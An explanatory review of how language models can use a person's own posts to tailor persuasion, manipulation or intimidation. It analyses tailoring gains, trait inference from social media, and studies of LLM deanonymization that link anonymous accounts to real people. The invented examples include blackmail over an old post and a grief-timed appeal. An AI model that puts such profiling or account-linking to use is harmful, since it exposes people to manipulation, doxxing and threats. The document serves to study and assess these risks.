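# Using a person's own writing to persuade or intimidate them with language models

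## How a person's writing becomes input to a message aimed at them

*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) defines personalized persuasion as tailoring a message's content to someone's preferences, needs and motivations. Salespeople have always done some of this face to face. Doing it in writing for thousands of strangers used to cost too much, because somebody had to find out about each person and then write a message to suit them. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do both jobs. The information it needs about a person is often public, in the posts, comments and reviews they have written over the years.

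Researchers disagree about how much more effective a message is when the model has read those posts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the disagreement comes from studies using "personalization" to mean different things.

In an invented example, a 67-year-old named Ruth posts on a town forum. Over two years she has complained about potholes on her cycling route, asked where to buy a valve for an old radio, and told a long story about getting her grandmother's radio to work. A community workshop wants volunteers for a Saturday repair morning. Without her posts, a language model might write that the workshop needs helpers and that people bring in broken things. If the prompt includes her posts, the same model might write that two people are bringing radios nobody else will try to fix, and that the doors open at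 ten, after the cyclists get back.

The plain invitation is a generic message, because the model had no information about its recipient. The one about the radios is a tailored message, and Ruth's posts are own-writing input, whether the model gets them in full or as a summary. She may be more likely to come if the invitation mentions the radios, but she may also wonder how a stranger knows about them. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article on Teeny and Matz's work, warns that too much personalization can backfire if it feels invasive.

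### Four forms of input

The simplest way to use Ruth's posts is to put them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. The model then has every detail, including the humming, the dates and the jokes. But people write a lot, and most of it is irrelevant. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, worked with r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. The person posting each opinion had written an average of 784 earlier posts and comments, and at most about 19,000. Somebody has to choose which ones to include, and topic is a poor guide. When Park and colleagues scored old posts by how well they helped a model predict which replies would earn a delta, the least helpful posts were more likely than the most helpful to share the topic or type of claim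 under debate. The scores may be quite noisy, though, because the three models used (GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, all much less capable than the models of late 2026) produced scores that barely matched on which posts were useful.

A summary can reduce Ruth's many posts to a short paragraph saying that she is retired, cycles, repairs old electronics and has no patience with the council. Anyone can reuse it, but it loses the episodes. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that work from people's browsing histories, agents that had only an extracted profile succeeded on 2.6% of the tasks that depended on a particular past episode, because the profile had dropped individual events and their dates. Browsing logs are not prose, but a summary of Ruth's posts would presumably lose the humming radio in the same way. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which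 is to fetch a few raw records for each request.

A summary's usefulness also depends on the purpose it was written for. Park and colleagues measured their predictions by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed deltas and false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.25 with no personal information and about 0.1 with summaries from three existing methods. Llama-3.3-70B went from 0.33 to about 0.41 with two of those methods, and to 0.47 with summaries from a model the team had trained for this task. Predicting which reply will persuade someone is different from writing one, but an accurate summary probably can also leave out details that a writer would need to persuade them.

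The list of inferred traits keeps less of what the person wrote. Guessing facts about people from their writing is called attribute inference, and for Ruth it might yield "woman, sixties, small town, centre-left", with no mention of the radio. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a field experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/ChangeMyView. One model read a poster's last 100 posts and comments and passed on five attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another group of models wrote the reply. Researchers like such lists because a questionnaire can supply the same items, which makes studies comparable. The list also connects the work to microtargeting, an older practice in which campaigns choose or write messages based on a person's recorded traits. The drawback is that an experiment can start with a hundred real posts but test only a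 five-word description of the person.

A model that has correctly identified a person's trait must still work out what follows from it. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built synthetic dialogues for *VIBE-Bench* in which a model had to infer, from clues about someone's personality, what kind of emotional support would suit them. The clues shared no words with the right answer, but the personalization methods they tested mostly relied on surface resemblance.

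Finally, one can train the model on the text, adjusting its internal weights until its next-word predictions lean towards what Ruth would have written. Training is good at reproducing style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models imitate well-known authors. Expert readers found the imitations faithful only after the researchers had trained a model on each author's complete works; examples in the prompt were not enough. But nobody can look up which of Ruth's posts a phrase came from, and the trained model may not retain particular facts. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weightless Fine-Tuning* that each author also needs a separate training run and separately stored weights, and that training must be repeated whenever the author writes something new. These requirements are much less of a burden for someone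 with one target than for a company with a million users, given that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid a median of $81 per author for training and generation together.

A model can also be trained on what persuades a person instead of how the person sounds. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) compared recent posts, relevant posts, summaries and several kinds of training on r/ChangeMyView, using two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Training on which replies had changed that person's mind before gave the best results. Each person studied had publicly awarded at least ten deltas, which users give to replies that change their view. Hardly anyone else leaves such a record, and a stranger writing to Ruth wouldn't have one for her.

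### Four uses

A sender needs different things from the posts depending on the message's purpose. To argue with Ruth about closing the high street to cars, a model needs her views and the experiences behind them, so a good summary of the posts may be enough.

Imitating Ruth's writing style is a separate aim. Her writing is clipped and dry, so the message is too, whatever its purpose. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists mimicry among the features that help a system build trust and rapport. To imitate her style, a model needs her raw text or training on it, because a list of her traits doesn't contain any of her writing.

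Impersonation differs from these uses because the reader has to believe the message came from someone who didn't send it. If the model poses as Ruth in a note to her sister, the sister is the target, but the writing it imitates is Ruth's. If it poses as Ruth's friend from the cycling club, it may learn from Ruth's posts that the friend exists and what they joke about, but it needs the friend's writing to imitate the friend's voice. Studies of imitation are therefore relevant to impersonation, but they don't show what a target's own posts contribute.

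Ruth once posted that she had called in sick to go cycling. A sender could threaten her with a message that quotes the post and names her old employer. The sender would need the post's exact wording and date, but no analysis of her personality or writing style. The form of input that works best for changing opinions may be useless for blackmail, so a test of one use is weak evidence about the others.

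### Persuasion, manipulation and intimidation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use "persuasion" more broadly, for any influence that a person could in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. They don't count coercion or exploitation as persuasion.

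Simon's narrower sense of persuasion is more useful here because the same post can supply either a reason to offer its writer or a weakness to exploit. In this sense, persuasion is influence by reasons open to inspection, while manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Intimidation is influence by threat or fear, and includes blackmail, extortion and public shaming. It overlaps with what El-Sayed and colleagues call verbal coercion, but they also list threats and fearmongering as manipulative strategies, so the boundaries between these categories aren't fixed.

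El-Sayed and colleagues show persuasion blending into manipulation with the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. The mix can be subtler when the message draws on a person's own writing. Suppose a heart charity finds the date of Ruth's husband's death in her posts and writes to her on the anniversary, and every figure in the letter is true. She can check the figures, but if the letter persuades her mainly through its timing, it is manipulation, and an outside reader could not easily tell. Personal knowledge can also serve rational persuasion, which is how El-Sayed and colleagues classify giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break. They see little inherent harm in personalization, but a real danger that it makes manipulation more effective.

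A forged notice can be both manipulation and intimidation. Suppose Ruth receives a fake letter saying that the council will fine her for her posts about potholes. The letter influences her through fear, which is intimidation, but it also deceives her, which is manipulation.

Whether a message persuades or intimidates can depend on who controls the harm. Suppose a neighbour warns Ruth that her posts reveal when her house is empty and that burglars could read them. The warning is frightening, but it is true and she can check it. The same facts become a threat if the neighbour promises to give her schedule to someone who might misuse it unless she drops her complaint about the hedge.

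Experiments rarely separate the effects of good reasons from the effects of tricks. Akbulut and colleagues study manipulation, but they call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because a person who has changed their mind may have responded to good reasons, tricks or both.

### The gain from tailoring

The quantity at issue is a difference between two messages by the same model on the same subject:

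gain from tailoring = effect of the tailored message − effect of the generic message

Many published studies compare a tailored message with no message, so their results combine the gain from tailoring with the effect the model could have had without knowing who was reading. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, people who read a tailored message end up 9 points more favourable than people who read nothing, and people who read a generic message end up 8 points more favourable. A researcher can truthfully report that personalized messages moved opinion by 9 points, though tailoring added 1 of those points.

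Comparing a personalized model with a person also mixes the effect of the profile with the effect of using a model. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, replies that used a profile of the poster's inferred traits earned a delta 18.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the same models without the profile and 2.7% for the forum's human commenters. The models led the humans by about 14 percentage points without the profile and about 15 with it.

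The "generic" replies in the experiment were already tailored by the stricter definition, because the models had read the post they were answering, which the target had just written. The difference therefore shows only how much five inferred traits added when the models already had a statement of the person's view. Giving a model some of a person's writing, rather than none, could well add more.

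A message might improve because the model had more material to work with, whoever that material was about. Few comparisons check for this. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang did so by swapping in other people's histories, and performance dropped. A persuasion experiment can use false personalization, which means tailoring a message to traits the recipient does not have. If Ruth responds as well to a message written for a 25-year-old footballer as to one written for her, tailoring the message to her traits did not make it more persuasive.

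### Units

Percentage points (pp) are differences between percentages. A rise from 16.8% to 18.0% is 1.2 pp, or a 7% relative increase. Some studies in this field use percentage points to report changes in the share of people who did something, such as awarding a delta. Others use them to report attitude change, the average shift in people's own stated view on a scale from 0 to 100. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. An average shift of 10 could come from everybody moving a little or from a few people moving a long way.

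Odds ratios look larger than the differences behind them. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.16 in favour of the trained model's imitations over human ones when expert readers judged style. Those readers picked the model's text about 74% of the time and the human's about 26%, which is less than three times as often. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the model's odds of winning were about 2.8 (0.74/0.26) and the human's about 0.35 (0.26/0.74). Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 8.

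A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. In the Zurich experiment, the interval ran from 13% to 25% for replies with a profile and from 12% to 23% for replies without one. The relevant interval for comparing them is the one around their difference. Assuming roughly equal groups of 160 posts, it runs from about 7 percentage points in favour of the generic replies to between 9 and 10 points in favour of the profiled ones. A study of that size could therefore have missed a useful gain or a modest loss from profiling.

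Finally, many studies ask people how convincing a message seems instead of measuring whether it moved them. These ratings of perceived persuasiveness are easy to collect, and people who rate a message highly do tend to shift more. But the better-rated of two messages may not shift people more, because generous raters may be easy to move whichever message they read. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on conversations about charitable giving in which an agent's emotional language and apparent personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. Tailored messages seem especially prone to this mismatch between how people respond to a message and what they do. Ruth might give the letter about the radios the highest rating for understanding her and still stay at home on Saturday, or she might find it creepy, rate it poorly, and go.

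## Why tailoring should help, and how much theory allows

Since the 1950s, some psychologists have argued that people's attitudes serve purposes, such as fitting in with friends or expressing a value, and that a persuader should address the purpose. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, reviewed the experiments that grew out of this idea, which they call motivational matching. For example, an appeal for volunteers that mentions networking works better on people who want relationships, and one that mentions benefits to society works better on altruists. Ruth might go to the repair morning because she loves old radios, because she wants company, or because she can't stand waste. Each motive calls for a different invitation, and her posts may show which motive she has.

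A tailored message may also get more attention. *How effective is tailored print communication?*, an early review of printed health advice, found that people were more likely to read and remember tailored material, and to see it as relevant or credible. Six of the eight studies that compared it with similar untailored material also found that the tailored version changed behaviour more. People have to notice a message before it can persuade them, though attention helps only if the message has something worth reading.

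Tailoring can also address a person's particular objections. Much of the research on health messages starts with a questionnaire about people's beliefs and tailors the message to the beliefs they lack. Someone who doubts that sunscreen protects their health gets evidence that it does. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that this assumes everyone cares about the same things, when some people might use sunscreen for their looks and not their health. Suppose Ruth has written that she would support closing the high street to cars if the bus still stopped outside the chemist. A generic leaflet has to cover air quality, parking and trade, while a tailored one can focus on the bus. A person's own writing seems especially useful here, because whoever writes a questionnaire has to anticipate the objection, while people who post about a subject tend to volunteer theirs.

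### Reasons to expect little

Tailoring can only help if people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute how much responses vary. If a new bus timetable would persuade nearly everyone who opposes the closure, the sender gains nothing by working out that Ruth wants to see it. Generic messages also have an advantage because their writers usually aim them at the average reader. If most of the town is worried about the bus, the ordinary leaflet will probably mention it.

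The sender may also guess wrong about the reader, and a wrong guess can reduce persuasion more than a correct one increases it. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, showed 1,101 American adults one of three adverts for a fictional charity working on crime and relations with the police. One appealed to liberal goals, one to conservative goals, and one was neutral. Among moderate liberals, the liberal advert improved attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations compared with the neutral one, and the conservative advert worsened them by 1.05. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) Across most of the political spectrum, the neutral advert did at least as well as the matching one.

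Their regression results imply that the conservative advert also gained only about 0.07 standard deviations among moderate conservatives. A sender who used it on people who look like moderate conservatives would also reach some moderate liberals. Each correct guess gains 0.07 and each mistake loses 1.05, so the sender must guess correctly about 94% of the time to match the neutral advert. Most tailored messages probably lose less when they reach the wrong person, since these adverts openly named their political side and the researchers designed them to provoke conflict.

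This result implies that a study comparing tailored messages with false personalization, without a generic message, overstates the benefit of a good match by including the damage from a bad one. It also suggests using someone's posts to learn what to leave out. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 689 people read about a volunteering opportunity at a recycling plant. When the description included a drawback that threatened one of the reader's main motives for volunteering, attitudes were 0.86 standard deviations lower than when the drawbacks were vague. A model given Ruth's complaints about the council might be more persuasive mainly because it leaves out that the council is paying for the tea.

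Finally, people may resent a message that is obviously about them. Kellogg Insight raises this possibility, but some evidence counts against a strong version of it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-ups warned people about political adverts tailored to their personality. The tailored adverts still kept an advantage. But a pop-up about personality is fairly mild exposure, and Ruth could react quite differently to a stranger who brings up her grandmother.

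### Experiments before language models

The older experiments on personalized persuasion vary a lot in their results, and they support a more modest claim than many people make for it. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report a widespread view that it is among the most effective messaging strategies.

*Does tailoring matter?* (2007), a meta-analysis by Noar and colleagues, pooled 57 studies of tailored printed health material with 58,454 participants. The average effect on health behaviour was r = .074, where r is the correlation between which material people received and what they did afterwards. If the tailored and comparison groups were the same size and half of all participants changed their behaviour, this would mean that roughly 54% of the tailored group changed, against 46% of the comparison group. The effect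 varied with the behaviour, the length of follow-up and what the comparison group received, among other things, so the average doesn't isolate the gain from tailoring.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found a larger average effect, r = .20, when they pooled 702 experiments on motivational matching published up to 2018. That figure also mixes several comparisons. Matched messages beat messages that conflicted with the reader's motives by r = .30, but they beat generic messages by only .17. Matching to a characteristic of the person also gave .17, compared with .22 for matching to the situation or the product, such as stressing taste in a chocolate advert. The most relevant estimate for a message to Ruth is therefore .17, which is still more than twice the figure for tailored health material.

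The 95% prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of a new study would probably fall, mostly ran from −.20 or below to above .50, so a new experiment could easily find that matching does nothing, backfires, or works very well. The effect of matching was below .10 among patients and people at risk of illness, and it shrank over time. It was .17 in studies that measured people's motives directly and .14 in studies that inferred them from something else, such as nationality, a difference small enough to be chance. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to infer traits, but the two groups of studies also differed in other ways.

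Most of these experiments took place in controlled settings, but Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran theirs as real Facebook campaigns. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers targeted users by their Likes, the pages and interests they had publicly endorsed. A database of users who had taken a personality questionnaire showed, for example, that people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts, so ads aimed at people with that Like reached a more introverted audience than usual.

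In the first study, a British beauty retailer's adverts reached about 3.1 million women. Some adverts suited extraverts and others suited introverts, and each type went to both audiences. Women who saw an advert that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, although they were no more likely to click. The campaign produced only 390 purchases, about 15 per 100,000 women who saw matched adverts and 10 per 100,000 who saw mismatched ones. In a second study, of a crossword app, matching raised installations by a factor of 1.31, with most of the effect among people low in openness to experience, who tend to prefer the familiar.

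Neither study included a generic advert, so the results combine the benefit of a match with any harm from a mismatch. The third study came closer to measuring the gain from tailoring. The makers of a puzzle game already advertised to an audience that turned out to be introverted, and the researchers compared the company's usual advert ("Ready? FIRE!") with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day. About 37 in every 10,000 people who saw the calmer advert installed the game, compared with 32 in every 10,000 who saw the usual one. The difference could partly be because the calmer advert was a better advert for anyone, although Matz and colleagues give evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

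A more serious criticism of all three studies is that the matched and mismatched adverts may have reached different kinds of people within the same audience. When an advertiser picks an audience, Facebook's delivery system decides which members see each advert, and it favours people who seem likely to respond to that advert. In the crossword study, the matching advert reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatching one reached 8,926, whereas random assignment would have produced roughly equal numbers. The results of the first two studies held up after adjusting for age, but a delivery system can sort people by much more than age. Some of the apparent effect of matching could come from differences in who saw each advert, and it's hard to say how much.

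Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, avoided this problem by assigning adverts at random in online surveys. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people first watched one of many video adverts about either a US immigration bill or universal basic income, or saw only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advert would work best on which kind of person. They then tested the model's choices on over 5,000 new people, comparing them with a randomly chosen advert and with the advert that had done best overall.

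Choosing each person's advert by one characteristic, such as party, could be about 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advert. Using more characteristics, up to four, brought no further benefit. The advantage differed considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a different kind of campaign.

This is better evidence than the Facebook studies, because the comparison is with a strong generic message. But a 70% increase in a small effect still adds little. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 adverts that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. In 2020 the average advert for candidates below the presidential level moved vote choice by 1.2 percentage points. A 70% increase would add about 0.8 points, if a result about policy support carries over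 to votes.

### A limit on choosing the right message

Some simple arithmetic shows why gains like these tend to be small. Suppose a sender has K finished messages that work equally well on average. Ruth would respond to each one a bit more or a bit less than the average person does. Assume that these personal differences are independent from one message to the next and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of s percentage points. The sender can't see the differences but can predict them, and the predictions have a correlation of r with the truth. (This r measures the accuracy of predictions, whereas the r in the meta-analyses measured the effect of a message.)

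The sender picks the message with the highest prediction. If we put the predictions on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of K predictions will be, on average, m(K), the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Predictions are imperfect, so the winning message won't be as good as it looks. For each standard deviation by which a prediction exceeds the average, Ruth's true response exceeds it by only r × s on average. Multiplying the two gives

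gain from tailoring ≈ r × s × m(K)

With r = 0.3, s = 1 and K = 10, the gain is 0.3 × 1 × 1.54, or about 0.46 percentage points. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody can measure s directly, because reading one message affects how a person responds to the next. The table shows the gain in percentage points for other values of r and s, still with ten messages.

| Spread of personal responses (s) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
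|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pp | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 1 pp | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 3 pp | 0.46 | 1.38 | 2.77 |

The gain from tailoring grows in direct proportion to the accuracy of the predictions and to the spread of responses. It grows much more slowly with the number of messages. Going from ten messages to a thousand raises m(K) only from 1.54 to about 3.24, so a model that can write a thousand variants for almost nothing raises the gain from 0.46 to 0.97 percentage points. Doubling the accuracy of the predictions would do nearly as much. The formula may also explain why extra characteristics didn't help Tappin and colleagues. If party already accounted for most of what was predictable about people's responses, the other traits would hardly have raised r.

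Two of the assumptions overstate the benefit of tailoring. First, s should include only the part of Ruth's response that is specific to a message. If she is easily persuaded by any message, the generic one benefits too. Suppose her total response has a standard deviation of 1 point, but general persuadability accounts for three quarters of the variance. The specific part then has a standard deviation of half a point, and the gain falls by half.

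Second, some messages work better than others on average, and a sender can exploit that without knowing anything about Ruth. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the true average effects of adverts had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race and 0.5 in other 2020 races. By the same arithmetic, a campaign that could always identify the best of ten adverts would gain about 0.46 points over a typical one in the presidential race and 0.77 in the others. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on what tailoring adds over the best generic message, because the message that suits Ruth best may be one that works poorly in general.

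Identifying the best advert is difficult, too. Hewitt and colleagues tested many popular theories about what makes political adverts persuasive and found that none explained much. Features that predicted success in 2018 often didn't in 2020. If it's that hard to predict how an advert will affect people on average, a correlation of 0.3 with one person's particular response might be too much to expect.

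The motivational matching experiments seem to have found much larger gains than this. An r of .17 corresponds to about a third of a standard deviation, which would be 8 or 9 points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 25. To gain that much by choosing between two messages, even with perfect predictions, s would have to be at least 15 percentage points. Perhaps people differ that much in their first impressions of an unfamiliar phone or charity, but this is much harder to believe about an election in which the average advert moves people by a point or two. The limit therefore depends heavily on the subject, and a result from consumer advertising is weak evidence about politics.

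How much the effect matters also depends on the sender. A campaign that could shift an extra 0.46% of a million voters would gain 4,600 votes, which can decide a close race. Someone who only wanted to change Ruth's mind would hardly notice the difference.

### Where the limit breaks down

The formula describes choosing from a fixed set of messages, but a language model can write a new one. If the model only produces many similar drafts and picks one, that is just a larger K. A message built around Ruth's grandmother's radio is different, because it might mean a great deal to her but would mean nothing to almost everyone else in town. Responses to it wouldn't follow a bell curve, since nearly all of them would be close to zero and one might be large. It would also work less well on average than the other messages, and nobody would send it to the whole town. Its effect depends on whether the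 radio has any bearing on Ruth's decision to come, which the formula doesn't account for.

Conversation also weakens the limit. If a model argues with Ruth about the high street, she will probably state her objections, so the model doesn't have to predict them from old posts. It can then try another argument, so both its information and its messages change as they talk.

Threats fit the formula worst. A sender who wants to frighten Ruth with her post about calling in sick doesn't need ten candidate messages. A generic letter claiming to know the recipient's secret might worry very few people, while a letter that quotes the post might worry Ruth a great deal, and nearly all of that difference comes from one true fact. If she had never written the post, knowing her age, politics and taste in radios would be little help to the sender.

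## What models can infer from a person's posts

Anyone who finds Ruth's post about calling in sick can quote it. She never stated her income, her political party or how easily she worries, so a model would have to guess those from hints. Some of these guesses are now very accurate, while others are little better than chance.

### Facts about a person's life

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight facts about each user. In one example, a user mentioned getting stuck on the way to work while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models and was right 85.5% of the time overall. It scored 97.8% on sex, 91.5% on relationship status, 86.2% on location, 78.3% on age, 71.6% on occupation and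 62.5% on income.

The researchers could not ask these users for the truth, so they read the comments themselves and kept only the answers they were fairly certain of, 1,066 out of a possible 4,160. The test left out about three quarters of the facts, presumably because most people had revealed too little. The 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader who had found enough evidence to answer. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports accuracy of 85% or more for GPT-4 on Reddit users, but there too the researchers judged the answers.

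*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) had better evidence of people's true age and sex. Some Reddit forums let users attach a label to their name, and many put their age and sex in it. The team started from PANDORA, an existing dataset of Reddit comments by such people, and removed comments in which the writer stated either fact. After this and other filtering, 93,591 comments by 208 people remained. Their system, which used GPT-4o to organize the clues in each person's history, got age right for 80.8% of people (counting a close guess or a range that contained the true age) and sex right for 88.5%. Giving GPT-4o the whole history worked better, with 92.1% accuracy across the two facts, although seven people's histories were too long for it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the newer models would probably do at least as well.

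Models can infer broad facts about a person more easily than specific ones. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested how well models could guess people's occupations from 50 tweets, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse when the job categories were more specific.

A political campaign would care most about party affiliation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o to sort Americans into Republicans and Democrats using only what they had written on other subjects. It reached an F1 of 0.69 on a debating site where people had declared their party, and 0.80 on Reddit. With two groups of equal size, that means roughly 69% and 80% of the guesses were right, compared with 50% by chance. Posts about religion and science revealed more than posts about sport or music.

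The Reddit figure probably overstates the model's accuracy for most people. Lee and colleagues chose users whose comments were popular in r/Conservative or r/democrats, and who are likely to be unusually partisan in everything they write. Moderates must be harder to classify, and in the charity advert experiment wrong guesses about them did so much damage that a sender had to guess correctly about 94% of the time.

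### Personality and values

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 Facebook updates of 1,000 people who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. The models' trait scores had an average correlation of .29 with the questionnaire scores. Older programs trained specifically for this task had reached about .37. For 68 of the users, ratings by Facebook friends correlated with the users' own answers at about .30, so the models were about as accurate as friends, though neither was very accurate.

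Newer models have not clearly improved on this. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even when averaged across both models and both years, the scores correlated only weakly with users' own questionnaire answers, from .13 for neuroticism to .23 for extraversion. The correlations were low partly because the questionnaire had just two questions per trait, and correcting for that raises the range to between .18 and .31. The corrected range is a fairer guide to how useful the scores would be for persuasion, since a person's real trait should matter more than how they filled in a form. These results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier study's, because these users posted less and the analysis removed any accuracy that came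 from guessing age and sex.

The two models' descriptions matched each other, with correlations from .58 to .83, far more closely than they matched the people described. A sender who checked one model's reading of Ruth against another's could easily take their agreement as a sign of accuracy when both were wrong.

To see what a weak correlation does to individuals, suppose a sender has one letter for the more extraverted half of a town of 1,000 adults and another for the rest. If true scores and guessed scores both follow bell curves, and r is the correlation between them, then

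share of people in the correct half = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = .20, 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π is about 0.564, so the model puts 56.4% of people in the correct half. Out of 1,000 people, 564 get the right letter and 436 get the wrong one, compared with 500 of each from tossing a coin.

| Correlation between guess and truth | Share in the correct half | Wrong letters per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| .13 | 54% | about 460 |
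| .20 | 56% | about 440 |
| .31 | 60% | about 400 |
| .50 | 67% | about 330 |
| .90 | 86% | about 140 |

Writing only to people with extreme predicted scores helps a little. If predicted and actual extraversion correlate at r = .20, about 64% of the people in the town's top tenth by predicted score would actually be in its more extraverted half.

The errors also compound, because even a person's true trait only loosely predicts their response to a message. Suppose extraversion has a correlation of .3 with how much better someone responds to one message than another. If the model's guess has a correlation of .2 with extraversion, and the posts reveal nothing else useful, the guess will correlate with the response at only about .06 (.2 × .3). Under the earlier formula for choosing among ten messages, with personal responses spread by 1 percentage point, tailoring would gain 0.46 points if the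 model knew the person's true extraversion, but only 0.09 points using its guess.

Values are harder to assess, partly because the evidence comes from chats with a model and not from posts. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model guessed how people would rate 19 values on a six-point scale. Its guesses matched their actual ratings exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point up to half the time. Participants also compared a chart of the model's guesses with one based on their own survey answers, without knowing which was which, and 75% thought the survey chart described them better.

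None of these studies tested whether a model can infer a weakness that someone has not disclosed, such as loneliness or a habit of trusting officials. Marengo and colleagues cite research in which models assessing people's mental health agreed closely with human evaluators, but the models and the evaluators could both be wrong. If someone has disclosed a weakness, as Ruth would by posting about her husband's death, a model can read about it directly.

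Persuasion therefore seems to depend mostly on things that models infer badly, such as a person's motives, values and likely reactions. A model doesn't have to infer what the person has said outright. Ruth's remark about the bus stop is more useful to someone arguing for closing the high street than an estimate of her agreeableness. This is a reason to expect her actual posts to be more helpful for persuading her than a list of inferred traits.

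### Linking accounts to one person

Intimidation depends more on knowing who a person is, where they live and who would care about what they wrote. If Ruth had posted about her sick day under a false name, nobody could threaten her with it until they connected the account to her.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how often models can make that connection from text. They report precision, the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall, the share it identified of all the people it could have identified. A system that guesses only when it is almost certain has high precision and low recall.

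In the main test, researchers gave the system 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it look for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. They had removed names and links from the accounts. GPT-5.2 made the final comparison. At 99% precision, the system correctly identified 45.1% of the people (about 445), named the wrong account for four or five, and made no guess about the rest. An older matching method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings, identified about one person at the same precision.

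Success depended heavily on how much people had revealed. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' activity in one film forum with their activity in others, using only opinions about films, and correctly matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third test, they split users' Reddit histories into two parts a year apart and correctly matched the parts for about a third of users at 99% precision.

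These tests are probably easier than real cases. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their own LinkedIn pages, so they weren't trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a main account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower in practice, but argue that a well-calibrated system shouldn't make more false accusations. They also estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a simpler version of the system would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

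A system can also identify people from what they say, without relying on their writing style. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini write 822 fictional interviews based on facts about real people, so the text did not carry those people's own style. The best models with web search, including the downloadable Kimi K3, named the right person 47 to 48% of the time. The models' stated confidence was a good guide to which guesses to trust. For the six strongest setups, keeping only the confident guesses raised the share that were correct from between 18% and 45% to between 89% and 97%.

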